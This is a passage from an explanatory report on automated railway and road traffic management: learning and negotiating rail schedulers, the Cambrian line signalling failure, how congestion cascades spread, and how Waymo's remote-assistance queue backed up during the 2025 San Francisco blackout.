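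Wider use would create another problem because each area is optimised separately. For example, if one area's program schedules a fast train to overtake a slow one while the neighbouring area's program is still using the old order, the neighbouring program may hold a third train far too long. DB InfraGO's solution is to pass each result to the neighbouring area for its next calculation, but the plans may take several rounds to settle.

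DB InfraGO also plans to build the assistant into its new control system. A dispatcher could then accept a recommendation on screen and send it straight to the signal setter. This would remove most of the phone calls, but both people would still have to approve the recommendation.

### Training a scheduler on Magdeburg

A German rail programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, is developing a scheduler that relies much more heavily on learning. In *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Roets and colleagues simulate trains that are controlled separately but share one neural network. The network sets each train's speed and the position of the next points, using data about the branching tracks ahead, nearby trains and, in less detail, distant ones. A train receives a reward of one for each scheduled stop it reaches and another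 for its final destination, and early rewards count for more.

Training covered 13 million steps of 20 seconds, or more than eight years of simulated traffic, and took about three days. Schneider and colleagues tested the scheduler on a detailed model of the railway around Magdeburg, with 29 stations and 343 kilometres of track. In 72 scenarios with 17 to 41 trains, it completed 94% of the requested journeys. It did equally well when a busy central track was blocked, although its training had probably never included that closure. It rerouted the trains that needed the track and moved others out of their way.

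The baseline was very weak and unlike the way any dispatcher works. It ran every train at full speed, chose at random between possible routes without any coordination, and completed only about 15% of journeys. A comparison with experienced dispatchers or a good optimiser would be much more informative. So would a measure of delay, because a train that arrives an hour late still counts as having completed its journey.

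A 94% success rate is also low for a railway. With 41 trains, two or three would not reach their destinations, and a single stranded train can block many others. Schneider and colleagues describe the results on the large network as promising but not yet perfect.

Speed is a stronger argument for the method. The scheduler produced plans covering about 42 minutes of traffic in under 30 seconds. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) claims that classical methods need more than an hour for 35 trains. However, an Austrian system described in FP1 MOTIONAL's *Real Time Intelligence* (2026), a collection of results from a European research project, used conventional search to resolve conflicts among up to 79 simulated trains in under 10 seconds. The two systems solve different problems in different detail, so their times aren't directly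 comparable, but learning is clearly not the only way to get a fast answer.

So far the German scheduler commands only simulated trains. In the planned system, it would send requests to set points directly to a digital interlocking, which would still be responsible for preventing collisions. The scheduler's first operational use is due on Stuttgart's suburban railway from 2029, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System*. Trains there are to accelerate and brake automatically with a driver on board.

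### When to let a train depart

*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) tests another learned method, which separates the decision to let a train enter the network from the decisions about its route. The tests used Flatland, an open-source simulator that represents a railway as a grid of cells and that European railway operators have used for public competitions.

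The split exists because a train departs only once but makes many moves afterwards. When Castagna and colleagues examined a single learned policy, fewer than 15% of its "forward" commands were departures, so it had few chances to learn when to release a train. A badly timed release can leave two trains facing each other on a single track. If neither can reverse, both are stuck, which programmers call a deadlock.

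The method has two policies. The first decides whether to release a waiting train or hold it, based on how crowded the network is and where the train's path would conflict with others. Once the train is moving, the second decides at each set of points whether to keep to the planned path, take an alternative or stop. The method is "semi-hierarchical" rather than fully hierarchical because the first policy does not control the train after departure.

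Castagna and colleagues compared it with conventional planning rules and earlier learned controllers on networks with 7 to 80 trains. They report that it nearly doubled the number of trains that reached their destinations and kept deadlocks below 5%. These baselines are stronger than Magdeburg's, but the simulated railway is simpler. Every train runs at the same constant speed, communication never fails, and there is always enough staff and rolling stock. Using only one speed leaves out part of a dispatcher's problem, since the best order in the single-track example depended on the freight train being slower than the express.

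No person approves the software's decisions in the simulation. The software may also cancel trains in heavy congestion. This keeps the network moving, but passengers left on a platform might reasonably expect a person to have decided to cancel their train.

### Trains that negotiate

A third approach, self-organising traffic management, also gives each train its own decision-maker but uses written optimisation rules instead of learned ones. Naldini, Oddi and colleagues designed it partly for railways where competing companies share the track (*Self-organizing railway traffic management*, 2026). A company may not want its rivals to know why delaying a particular train would be expensive, and this method lets it act on that cost without revealing it.

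First, the software for each train identifies the other trains it might soon conflict with. It then works out several possible plans for this group and shares them. Over repeated rounds, each train's software selects a plan that suits that train and is compatible with the plans selected for neighbouring trains. The control centre combines the selected plans and resolves any remaining conflicts.

In the single-track example, with the express arriving at 12:02, suppose each train's software counts its own delay ten times as heavily as the other's. For the freight train's software, the weighted delay is 10 × 6 = 60 if the freight train goes second and 8 if it goes first. For the express's software, it is 10 × 8 = 80 if the express goes second and 6 if it goes first. Each program gets a lower figure by sending its own train first, so one has to give way. I suspect a real railway would need rules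 for this negotiation, because a company could gain by programming its software to resist giving way.

Naldini and colleagues simulated a busy line between Segrate and Ospitaletto in northern Italy and found that their method consistently produced less total delay than an advanced central optimiser. They attribute the advantage to splitting the problem into smaller ones, which are quicker to solve well. A central optimiser with unlimited time and perfect forecasts would be very unlikely to produce more delay than their method.

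This is a much better baseline than a program that sends trains at random, although the result still comes from simulation. The control centre's software issues the final plan, so the negotiation doesn't let each train set its own route. Engineers can also trace why the system made a decision, because it contains no learned policy.

### What happens if the dispatcher does nothing

The trials collected by FP1 MOTIONAL show how the final decision could gradually move from people to software. In the simulated Austrian system, a conflict appears on the dispatcher's map with a countdown. The dispatcher can choose another solution, but if the countdown runs out, the software applies its own. A dispatcher who is too busy to respond therefore lets the software make a change, whereas with ADA-PMB the trains' order would stay the same.

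An Italian system goes further, with a mode that detects and resolves conflicts without human intervention. It has reached level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which means engineers have validated it in realistic conditions but it isn't ready for everyday service. By contrast, software tested with Estonian data resolves conflicts automatically during a rush and then returns control to dispatchers, because they have a wider range of solutions to choose from.

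A Spanish prototype uses one large language model to propose a solution and another to challenge it, but a person must approve the result. In Sweden, a traffic controller used a system that relied partly on machine learning with real passenger trains. Its neural network estimated how long each train would take but did not command the points. A conventional optimiser used the estimates to propose where trains should pass each other on a single-track line.

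No machine-learning system is known to control points on a main line today. The automatic systems that do, such as Britain's, follow written rules. The evidence comes mostly from Europe, so a machine-learning system elsewhere could have been missed.

### Green flags on the Cambrian line

All of these schedulers depend on the safety layer to block dangerous commands. In a 2017 failure in Wales that did not involve AI, part of that layer lost safety-critical data while the signallers' screen showed that everything was normal.

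Since 2011, a control centre at Machynlleth has sent drivers on the Cambrian lines their permission to move and their speed limits by radio, instead of by trackside signals. Onboard equipment also uses these limits to supervise the train's speed. In October 2017, seven temporary limits were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, says that the computer that sends the line's signalling data restarted itself shortly after 23:00 on 19 October. The restart was a safe response to a conflict over permission to use a piece of track, and similar restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. But it also erased the temporary speed limits. A second computer should have sent them again, but part of its software had failed, probably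 because of a corrupted database.

Before trains could resume, the signallers had to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list. The two matched, because the screen still showed data from before the restart. Every limit had a green flag, and the button to resume service was active. The signallers followed the procedure and let the trains resume.

The next morning, three trains ran over the line and their drivers reported no problems. A fourth then passed through a 30 km/h limit near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The driver reported a fault with the cab display, and a technician investigating it found that the limits were missing. Normal service resumed at 15:50, almost six hours later.

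The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had relied on the signallers' check as an independent safeguard. However, the software that failed to send the limits also processed the data for the screen, so one fault caused both the system and the check to fail. On a French high-speed line with a similar design, the limits had been moved to memory that survives a restart. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers checked the screen.

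There were signs of the fault, but nobody had reason to look for them. After a normal restart, the flags disappear and return one by one, but in this failure they would all have returned at once, already green. The computer would also have briefly displayed an error message in an equipment room where nobody normally works. RAIB thinks the staff would probably not have understood the message, because neither their training nor the manual covered it.

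The Cambrian line case shows that a safety layer can be fail-safe for some failures but not for others. A broken track-circuit wire keeps a signal red, but when a speed limit was missing on the Cambrian line, the system acted as if none applied, so trains could exceed it. A scheduler above such a system, whether or not it uses machine learning, could send a train along a correctly locked route and still endanger people at a level crossing.

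RAIB recommended a technical solution that would not rely on signallers to check the reloaded limits. In March 2024, the rail regulator marked the last two of RAIB's five recommendations as closed (Stewart, 2024).

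## How a local disturbance spreads across a network

A control room can usually handle a broken-down van or a late train driver. It starts to lose operational control if the delay spreads to other streets or lines faster than staff can respond. On roads, delay spreads mainly when queues run out of space. On railways, it also spreads when delayed trains and crews have other services to run later.

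### How one full street blocks the next

Suppose a street between two junctions has room for 30 cars. Twelve cars a minute arrive, but roadworks at the far end let only nine a minute leave. The queue grows by three cars a minute and fills the street in ten minutes. From then on, some drivers who get a green light at the junction behind have nowhere to go, and any who enter the junction anyway block the cross traffic.

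This spillback can speed up as it travels. Suppose 20 cars a minute reach the junction behind in a single lane, 12 bound for the full street and 8 turning off. The full street now takes only nine a minute. Drivers turning off are stuck behind those waiting to go straight on, so only six of them get through each minute. The flow drops from 20 cars a minute to 15, and the queue on this second street grows by five a minute, including two cars that weren't heading for the roadworks. If this street also has room for 30 cars, it fills in six minutes.

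An operator who spots the first queue after five minutes could stop it growing by holding back three cars a minute at the junction behind, if there is room for them. By minute 16 both streets are full, and the operator has to hold back traffic at several junctions at once. If arrivals on the first street then drop to eight a minute, its queue shrinks by only one car a minute and takes half an hour to clear.

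### When more cars mean less flow

Traffic engineers describe a whole district with a macroscopic fundamental diagram, which plots average flow against average density, the number of cars per kilometre of lane. Flow is density multiplied by speed. In a hypothetical district, 15 cars per kilometre at 30 km/h give a flow of 450 cars an hour, and 30 cars per kilometre at 20 km/h give 600. At 60 cars per kilometre, traffic slows to 7 km/h and the flow drops to 420.

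Beyond a critical density, each extra car slows the others so much that fewer get through in total. One reason is spillback, in which cars can't move on a green light because the street ahead is full. *Understanding congestion propagation by combining percolation theory with the macroscopic fundamental diagram* (Ambühl, Menendez and González, 2023) compares the network to a bathtub, with cars flowing in as they join the traffic and draining out as they finish their trips. Past the critical density, cars finish their trips at a lower rate, so the district keeps filling even if cars join no faster than before.

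In simulations of morning traffic in five cities, Los Angeles, Rio de Janeiro and San Francisco passed the critical density, but Boston and Lisbon did not. Flow fell in Boston and Lisbon too, but only because fewer people were travelling. An operator therefore can't tell from falling flow alone whether the rush hour is ending or the network is becoming gridlocked, and would need to check density or speed as well.

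In the three cities that passed the critical density, the number of separate congested clusters peaked at the same time as flow. The clusters then began to merge, and one soon covered a large part of the network. An operator could use the cluster count as a warning that small jams are about to join up, although nobody can be sure the count has peaked until it starts to fall. The simulations classify some streets as congested while they still carry nearly their full capacity, so the warning might come at a different time on real streets.

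### Modelling congestion as an infection

A jammed street can jam the streets that feed it, much as an infected person infects others. Saberi, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2020), in *A simple contagion process describes spreading of traffic jams in urban networks*, adapted a standard model of epidemics to describe this. The model divides streets into those that are congested (a share c), those that have recovered (r) and those that have flowed freely all along (1 − r − c). Two equations describe how the shares change:

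dc/dt = −μc + βkc(1 − r − c)

dr/dt = μc

Here k is the average number of streets that feed into a street, β is the rate at which a jam passes to one of them, and μ is the rate at which jams clear. At the start of the rush hour, when almost every street flows freely, each jammed street causes on average

R₀ = kβ/μ

new jams before it clears. If R₀ is 1 or less, congestion stays local. In a simulation of Melbourne, the fitted values were k = 2.12, β = 0.0577 and μ = 0.0812, which give an R₀ of about 1.5. Starting from a handful of jammed streets, the equations then predict a peak with about 6% of streets congested at once.

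Saberi and colleagues also fitted the model to Google speed data from Chicago, London, Melbourne, Montreal, Paris and Sydney for the morning of 27 June 2018. They counted a street as congested when its speed fell below a set fraction of the highest speed recorded there that day. When that fraction was 20%, R₀ was almost the same in all six cities despite their different layouts. This suggests that the overall rise and fall of congestion follows a fairly simple pattern.

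The study by Saberi and colleagues is weaker evidence that anyone can forecast a jam. They chose the parameter values that best matched each morning's data from the start of congestion to its end, but an operator would need those values near the start. They did not test the fitted model on a different day. In their simulations, R₀ rises with the number of people travelling, which a city can't easily measure in advance.

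The comparison with disease also has limits. A street doesn't become immune after a jam, but the model leaves out repeat jams. It assumes every street is equally likely to be next to a congested one, so it can't predict where the next jam will form. Part of the curve may reflect commuters setting out at similar times. Saberi and colleagues did find larger groups of jammed streets behind bottlenecks in a simulation of Melbourne than in a version with speeds assigned at random. But neighbouring streets can also jam together because the same commuters use them.

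Other models include location. *Unraveling reaction-diffusion-like dynamics in urban congestion propagation* (Bellocchi and Geroliminis, 2020) models congestion as spreading between connected roads and reports a promising match with speed data from about 20,000 taxis in Shenzhen.

### When a road network breaks apart

Whether people can still cross a city depends on which streets are congested as well as how many. *Unveiling Multistability in Urban Traffic Through Percolation Theory and Network Analysis* describes two occasions when about 4% of the network was congested in Nanjing, which the Yangtze River divides. Most of the network remained connected on one occasion, but on the other it split into smaller pieces because a road linking two areas had failed.

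Percolation theory studies how such breaks occur. If streets close at random, most drivers can at first find a way round. Once the share of closed streets nears a critical value, a few more closures split the network into separate pieces. This critical value can depend on the time of day. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Switch between critical percolation modes in city traffic dynamics*, found from GPS data that traffic in the working-day rush hour behaves like a grid in which places connect mainly to their neighbours, while at other times it behaves as if the grid also had long-distance links. A warning threshold set with midday data might therefore be wrong for the evening rush hour.

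Some streets matter much more than others to keeping the network connected. In *Percolation of heterogeneous flows uncovers the bottlenecks of infrastructure networks*, Hamedmoghadam, Jalili and colleagues (2021) developed a way to identify these streets that accounts for travel demand on each route. A later survey, *Forecasting Congestion and Enabling Proactive Management on Expressways During Public Holidays*, reports that easing congestion on a few such links brought significant gains across large networks. Even without a forecast, a short list of critical links helps an operator decide where to look first.

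### Stalled cars in Manhattan

Many cars stopping at once could break up a road network much faster than ordinary congestion. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), later published in *Physical Review E*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues calculated how many stopped cars it would take to break up Manhattan's road network. They assumed that hackers disable internet-connected cars, but a software fault that stopped cars in the same places would block the same streets.

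On a road with two lanes in one direction, two stalled cars block the way if they stand nearly side by side, with no room for another car to weave between them. The study sets the necessary gap at 14 metres, measured between the centres of the two cars. With n stalled cars placed at random in each lane of a road of length L, the chance of a blockage is

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)(2 − s/L)]^(n²)

where s is the 14 metres. On a one-kilometre road with six stalled cars in each lane, there are 36 possible pairs. Each pair has a 2.8% chance of blocking the road, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. A third lane with six more stalled cars would lower it to about 15%, because three cars would have to line up.

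Vivek and colleagues used the general form of this formula to open or close each street in Manhattan at random. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the network split into pieces of similar size. That density is roughly 10% of the cars that could fit on Manhattan's streets, or 30% of the cars there in moderate traffic. According to Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), stalling 20% of cars at rush hour would freeze traffic completely, and stalling 10% would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

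Stalled cars can block most of the roads in one neighbourhood even when most of the city's streets stay open. With 2,500 stalled cars across Manhattan, more than 95% of streets stayed open on average, but in one simulated case over 70% of the roads just south of Central Park were blocked.

These thresholds describe the moment after the cars stop. They leave out spillback, which would worsen congestion, so *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, a follow-up conference talk, calls the 20% figure an upper bound. They also leave out people pushing cars aside and tow trucks removing them, which would help. The thresholds assume the stopped cars are randomly positioned, but driverless taxis, which stopped in large numbers in San Francisco and Wuhan, may gather where passengers are. A fleet well below 10% of a city's cars could therefore still block its busiest streets.

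Vivek and colleagues suggest splitting connected cars among separate communication networks. If each of 20 networks served 5% of the connected cars, hacking any one network would have less than a 10% chance of breaking Manhattan's street network into disconnected parts.

### How one late train delays others

A late train can delay the trains behind it, but it can also cause delays on the other side of the country, because its carriages, driver and conductor may each have a different next job. Dekker and Panja (2021) traced these links using Dutch railway schedules in *Cascading dominates large-scale disruptions in transport over complex networks*.

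Timetables include spare time, called a buffer, between one job and the next. If a conductor has a 10-minute buffer and arrives 16 minutes late, the next train leaves 6 minutes late unless someone else can take over. When a train needs several things at once, the latest one sets its delay:

delay of the next departure = the largest value of (earlier delay − buffer), or zero if none is positive

Suppose a train is 30 seconds late with no buffer. Carriages due to join it are 300 seconds late, but a 120-second buffer reduces the delay they cause to 180 seconds. Two crew members each have a 600-second buffer. One is 720 seconds late, which causes a 120-second delay, and the other is 540 seconds late, which causes none. The train departs 180 seconds late because it has to wait for the carriages, which cause the longest delay.

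A real example is train 3028, which ran from Nijmegen, in the east of the Netherlands, to Alkmaar and Den Helder in the north-west. At Alkmaar, some of its carriages split off to form a train back to Nijmegen, and a crew member moved to a train towards The Hague. On the schedule for 3 December 2017, buffers would have absorbed any initial delay under 23 minutes. An initial delay of 38 minutes or more would have caused an even greater total delay to other services. This calculation assumes that no spare trains or crews are available and that dispatchers do not intervene.

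Dispatchers do a lot to limit the spread of delays by changing crews or cancelling trains. Dekker and Panja compared their model with records from 16 days. On days in the worst category, they attributed at least 21 hours of delay on average to reusing late trains and crews, compared with 6 hours on the quietest days. These totals include delay that dispatchers prevented. The comparison gives a rough estimate of what dispatchers achieved, because it relies partly on the model to judge what would have happened without their changes.

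Longer buffers would stop more delays from spreading, but trains and staff would spend more time waiting. A railway could also keep each train and crew on one line, so that a delay there has fewer ways to reach other lines. Both options make disruptions easier to control but give up some efficiency on normal days.

### When dispatchers lose the overview

Dutch railway researchers use the term "out of control" for cases in which dispatchers lose track of the overall situation and halt traffic, even though they still have the trains, crews and track to run some of it. Each cancellation leaves a train and its crew somewhere other than planned. After ten cancellations, dispatchers may have to locate ten trains and at least 20 people, and check how much longer each person may work, before they can rely on any new plan. Stopping everything can then be a sensible way to regain control.

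The closest documented case is the storm that hit the Netherlands in January 2018. Fallen trees and damaged overhead lines led the fire service to order station closures, and no trains ran from late morning until 14:00. Dekker and Panja report that the number of disruptions and the lack of an overview of available resources limited what staff could do about delays on crucial routes. The storm had also closed parts of the network, so the case doesn't show how many trains could have run if dispatchers had kept that overview.

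*Predicting transitions across macroscopic states for railway systems* (Dekker, Panja and colleagues, 2019) reports that a government investigation blamed a disruption in February 2012 on an unlucky combination of missing staff and two to three times the usual number of infrastructure faults.

Neither account blames autonomous software. In the 2018 case, dispatchers lost track of trains and crews, which made it harder to predict what would happen next and to intervene more precisely than with a general stop. Software that tracked every train and crew member could have helped if it had kept working during the storm.

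### What operators can foresee

Operators can sometimes foresee a cascade, at least on railways. Dekker and Panja tested their model on the delays of 11 December 2017, when a blizzard disrupted much of the Netherlands. Starting from the delays at 19:00, it predicted the total delay across the country fairly well for 90 to 120 minutes. An hour into the forecast, it also matched the pattern of delays in the centre and east, but not in the north and south.

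To measure this more precisely, they compared predicted and actual delays train by train. A score of 1 means the forecast got the pattern exactly right, and a score near 0 means it got almost nothing right. For forecasts half an hour ahead, the average score was 0.43 on the quietest days, 0.51 on normal days and 0.59 on the worst days. The model does better on bad days because more of the delay passes along scheduled links between trains and crews, while small random incidents matter more on quiet days.

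A score of 0.59 means the forecasts are useful but far from exact. The score also doesn't measure whether the predicted delays are the right size, since a forecast that doubled every delay would score the same. Some errors occur because dispatchers prevent the predicted delay. For example, if the model predicts that a late conductor will delay a train and a dispatcher finds a replacement, the forecast turns out wrong.

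Dekker, Panja and colleagues developed a method to warn of a large disruption up to 90 minutes ahead. From a year of Dutch rail data, they identified two disrupted states, one with delays concentrated on the line from Amsterdam through Rotterdam, and calculated how likely other patterns of delay were to develop into either one. Their system raises an alarm when the chance of entering such a state reaches 8%, so an alarm can be justified even if a disruption is unlikely. They count the timing of an alarm as correct if it is off by no more than 30 minutes. A control room could use the warning to call in spare crews, but would still have to guess which stations to send them to.

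Rail delays can build up away from the largest hubs. On one evening in March 2019, they were more concentrated around Metz, a fairly minor French railway hub, than in the whole Paris area, according to *Transformers à Grande Vitesse* (2021). On roads, *Empirical evidence for a jamming transition in urban traffic* (2021) found that the largest jam covered substantially different streets from day to day. Some weak streets were especially likely to start a jam, but the streets it spread to varied widely.

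The accuracy of road forecasts is harder to judge because there is no well-established score for roads comparable to the Dutch figures. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of traffic bottlenecks yields an early signal of heavy congestions* proposes a warning based on how bottlenecks develop. The contagion model fits past traffic well, but a good fit to past traffic does not show how accurately a model predicts future traffic.

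A reliable forecast that a district will pass its critical density in 20 minutes would be enough for an operator to start holding cars at its edges. Sending a tow truck or keeping a particular hospital route open also requires knowing exactly where the jam will spread, which is what current models are worst at predicting.

### Does adaptive control delay a breakdown?

Adaptive signals can prevent spillback if there is spare green time to reallocate. The street in the first example needs to release three more cars a minute. If the roadworks have closed a lane before the stop line, and the remaining lane discharges 30 cars a minute under green, the street needs about nine more seconds of green in a 90-second cycle. SCOOT can move a change of lights by up to four seconds at a time. At one such step per cycle, it could add the nine seconds in three cycles, or four and a half minutes, well before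 the street fills.

If the blockage is beyond the junction, extra green time is useless, but a controller that responds only to queue length would keep adding it. Even a good controller could leave an operator with less time to react, because a network running close to its critical density has little spare capacity when something goes wrong. Navigation apps may then send still more cars to the streets the signals have sped up.

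*Slower but Faster* (2026) reports one of the few direct tests of breakdown. Its simulation compares signals that organise themselves in response to local traffic with other forms of control, including a fully converted network where cars wait for gaps in circulating traffic. The converted network had the lowest delays on one street layout but gridlocked on another, where the simulator had to move about 1,350 jammed vehicles out of the way per run, compared with 263 under ordinary actuated signals.

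The self-organising signals avoided this gridlock, and traffic flow was still rising at the highest density tested. This is encouraging, but the test never pushed them past their critical density, so it doesn't show how many more cars they could have handled or how suddenly they would have failed.

A traffic control system designed to prevent a breakdown may have to delay some drivers on purpose. The survey on holiday traffic describes a method that holds cars at the boundary of a congested area and moves the boundary as the jam grows, so that small jams don't merge. SCOOT held cars in a similar way in Kingston, but with a fixed boundary. The drivers held outside wait at a red light while the road ahead still looks clear, and they need room to queue without blocking another junction.

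## When driverless cars ask for human help all at once

The Manhattan study assumed that hackers had stopped the cars, but an ordinary blackout stopped some in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, sent questions to human staff faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

### How a car gets an answer

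Suppose a driverless taxi comes to a street where a lorry half blocks the lane and a worker is waving cars through. The software identifies several possible moves but doesn't rate any of them with enough confidence to proceed. The car slows or stops and sends a question to a remote assistance centre, where a person looks at the scene and answers but doesn't steer or brake. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes the reply as a signal about the safest action, after which the car typically drives on.

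Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's assistants respond only when a car sends a request and don't watch the cars continuously, and that the software can reject their advice. A message typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, or 0.25 seconds if the centre is abroad, so almost all of the wait is for a person to become free and decide. Some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo told Congress in February 2026 that this had happened only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

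As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to the primary source, *Advice, not control*. The total workforce must be larger, because people work in shifts. About half of the assistants are in Arizona and Michigan and half are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The 70 include a US team that handles collisions, police and towing, so not all of them are free for routine questions.

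Whether 70 assistants are enough depends on how often the cars ask for help. If every car needed one minute of help per hour, 3,000 cars would keep 50 people busy. If each needed one minute every five hours, they would keep ten busy. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often their assistants help.

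### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were extended, so Texas law required drivers to wait. Four other vehicles went past anyway. The car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, though no crash occurred. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

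The software had stopped the car correctly, but a person's mistake set it moving again. Every company told Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The office also asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence, because Waymo requires only a local licence for its overseas staff. But this assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing probably doesn't explain the error. A typical signal delay of 0.15 seconds is also too short to explain it, although the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

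The case suggests that telling assistants to work faster is a risky way to make up for having too few of them. An assistant with two minutes to look at a bus is more likely to notice its stop arms than one with ten seconds and 50 other cars waiting.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas. Most of what is known about the robotaxis that day comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis as a passenger service. Waymo (2026) wrote one. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the police, fire and emergency departments.

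Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, the software also sent a person a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer. Some signals were dark by noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble crossing those intersections for the first few hours.

City records show that dispatchers sent firefighters to the burning substation at 2:18 pm. A Waymo car was blocking traffic there, and the firefighters had to move it before other crews could get through. SFMTA doesn't explain why the car had stopped. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to their depots because its facilities had lost power.

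Driverless cars' requests for human confirmation rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm. Replies slowed, leaving some cars waiting at dark junctions. At 5:14, dispatchers sent an ambulance, which came across a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

At 5:32, dispatchers sent firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and told robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of the area. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another crew a short distance away. A dispatcher called Waymo and was still on hold at 5:53.

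Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and, according to Mission Local (2025), announced the suspension a little after 7 pm. The city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm. Ending new bookings didn't clear the streets, because cars already on the road still had to finish their trips, park or drive back to a depot. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

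The hotline was also backed up. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Starting in July 2026, state law requires an answer within 30 seconds. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. Dispatchers also took 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with the usual 2,785, although the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars.

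There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, during another emergency. Dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

### Counting the stops

According to Waymo, 829 of its cars spent some time in the area affected by the blackout between noon and 11 pm, and together they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. A company spokesperson confirmed to The Voice of San Francisco that some cars stopped more than once. This count of stops is the most widely repeated number from the blackout, and it is often misreported as a count of cars. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both state that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo at first withheld its figures, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers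 and blackout timeline* (2026) reports.

The count of stops is a rough measure of disruption. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says its total may include cars that were only waiting in traffic. A car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes also counts the same as one that waited for two minutes. Waymo declined to tell a city hearing on 2 March 2026 how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

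After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, at least 63 times according to SFCTA. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. City records list at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, and SFMTA thinks that is an undercount because staff prioritize other work over record-keeping in an emergency.

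The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so most crossings went well. But one stopped car can disrupt a junction, and the city logged 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stalled Waymo blocked a city bus or tram, in one case for 41 minutes. The city accepts that it can't fully separate the effect of the stalled cars from that of the blackout.

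### How a queue of questions grows

Waymo has not disclosed how many requests its cars sent or how long each answer took, but an example with three invented values shows how a backlog can form. It assumes that the 7,000 crossings took place within 4.5 hours, that half of the cars asked for confirmation, and that each answer took an assistant two minutes.

7,000 crossings ÷ 270 minutes = about 26 crossings a minute

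26 × ½ = 13 requests a minute

13 × 2 minutes = 26 assistants fully occupied

With exactly 26 assistants, nobody would ever have a free moment, and that is too few in practice. Requests arrive unevenly, so an assistant is sometimes idle for a minute and can't use that minute later when five requests arrive together. Telephone engineers have a standard formula for this kind of queue:

average wait = P × s / (n − a)

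Here n is the number of assistants, a is the number needed to keep up (26), s is the time per answer (two minutes) and P is the chance that a request has to wait. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that some answers take much longer than others. As n falls towards 26, the denominator approaches zero and the wait rises steeply.

| Assistants available | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
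|---|---|---|
| 35 | 6% | 1 second |
| 30 | 35% | 10 seconds |
| 28 | 61% | 37 seconds |
| 27 | 79% | 94 seconds |
| 26 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

Going from 35 assistants to 30 adds nine seconds to the average wait, which hardly anyone would notice, but losing three more makes the wait nine times as long. A supervisor who watched only the average wait would have very little warning, because it stays short until the assistants are almost fully occupied.

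If only 20 assistants are available, they can answer ten requests a minute while 13 arrive, so the queue grows by three cars a minute. After half an hour, 90 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait nine minutes. If ten more assistants then start work, the team can answer 15 requests a minute, only two more than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another 45 minutes.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If one car in ten asked for help instead of one in two, about five assistants could keep up. If requests in the busiest hour came at twice the average rate, the company would need more than 52. The assistants also had to serve Waymo's other cities, and the figure of 70 dates from two months later. The example therefore can't show how many more assistants Waymo needed, but it shows how a service could run smoothly from noon and then deteriorate quickly at about 5 pm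 without any car breaking down.

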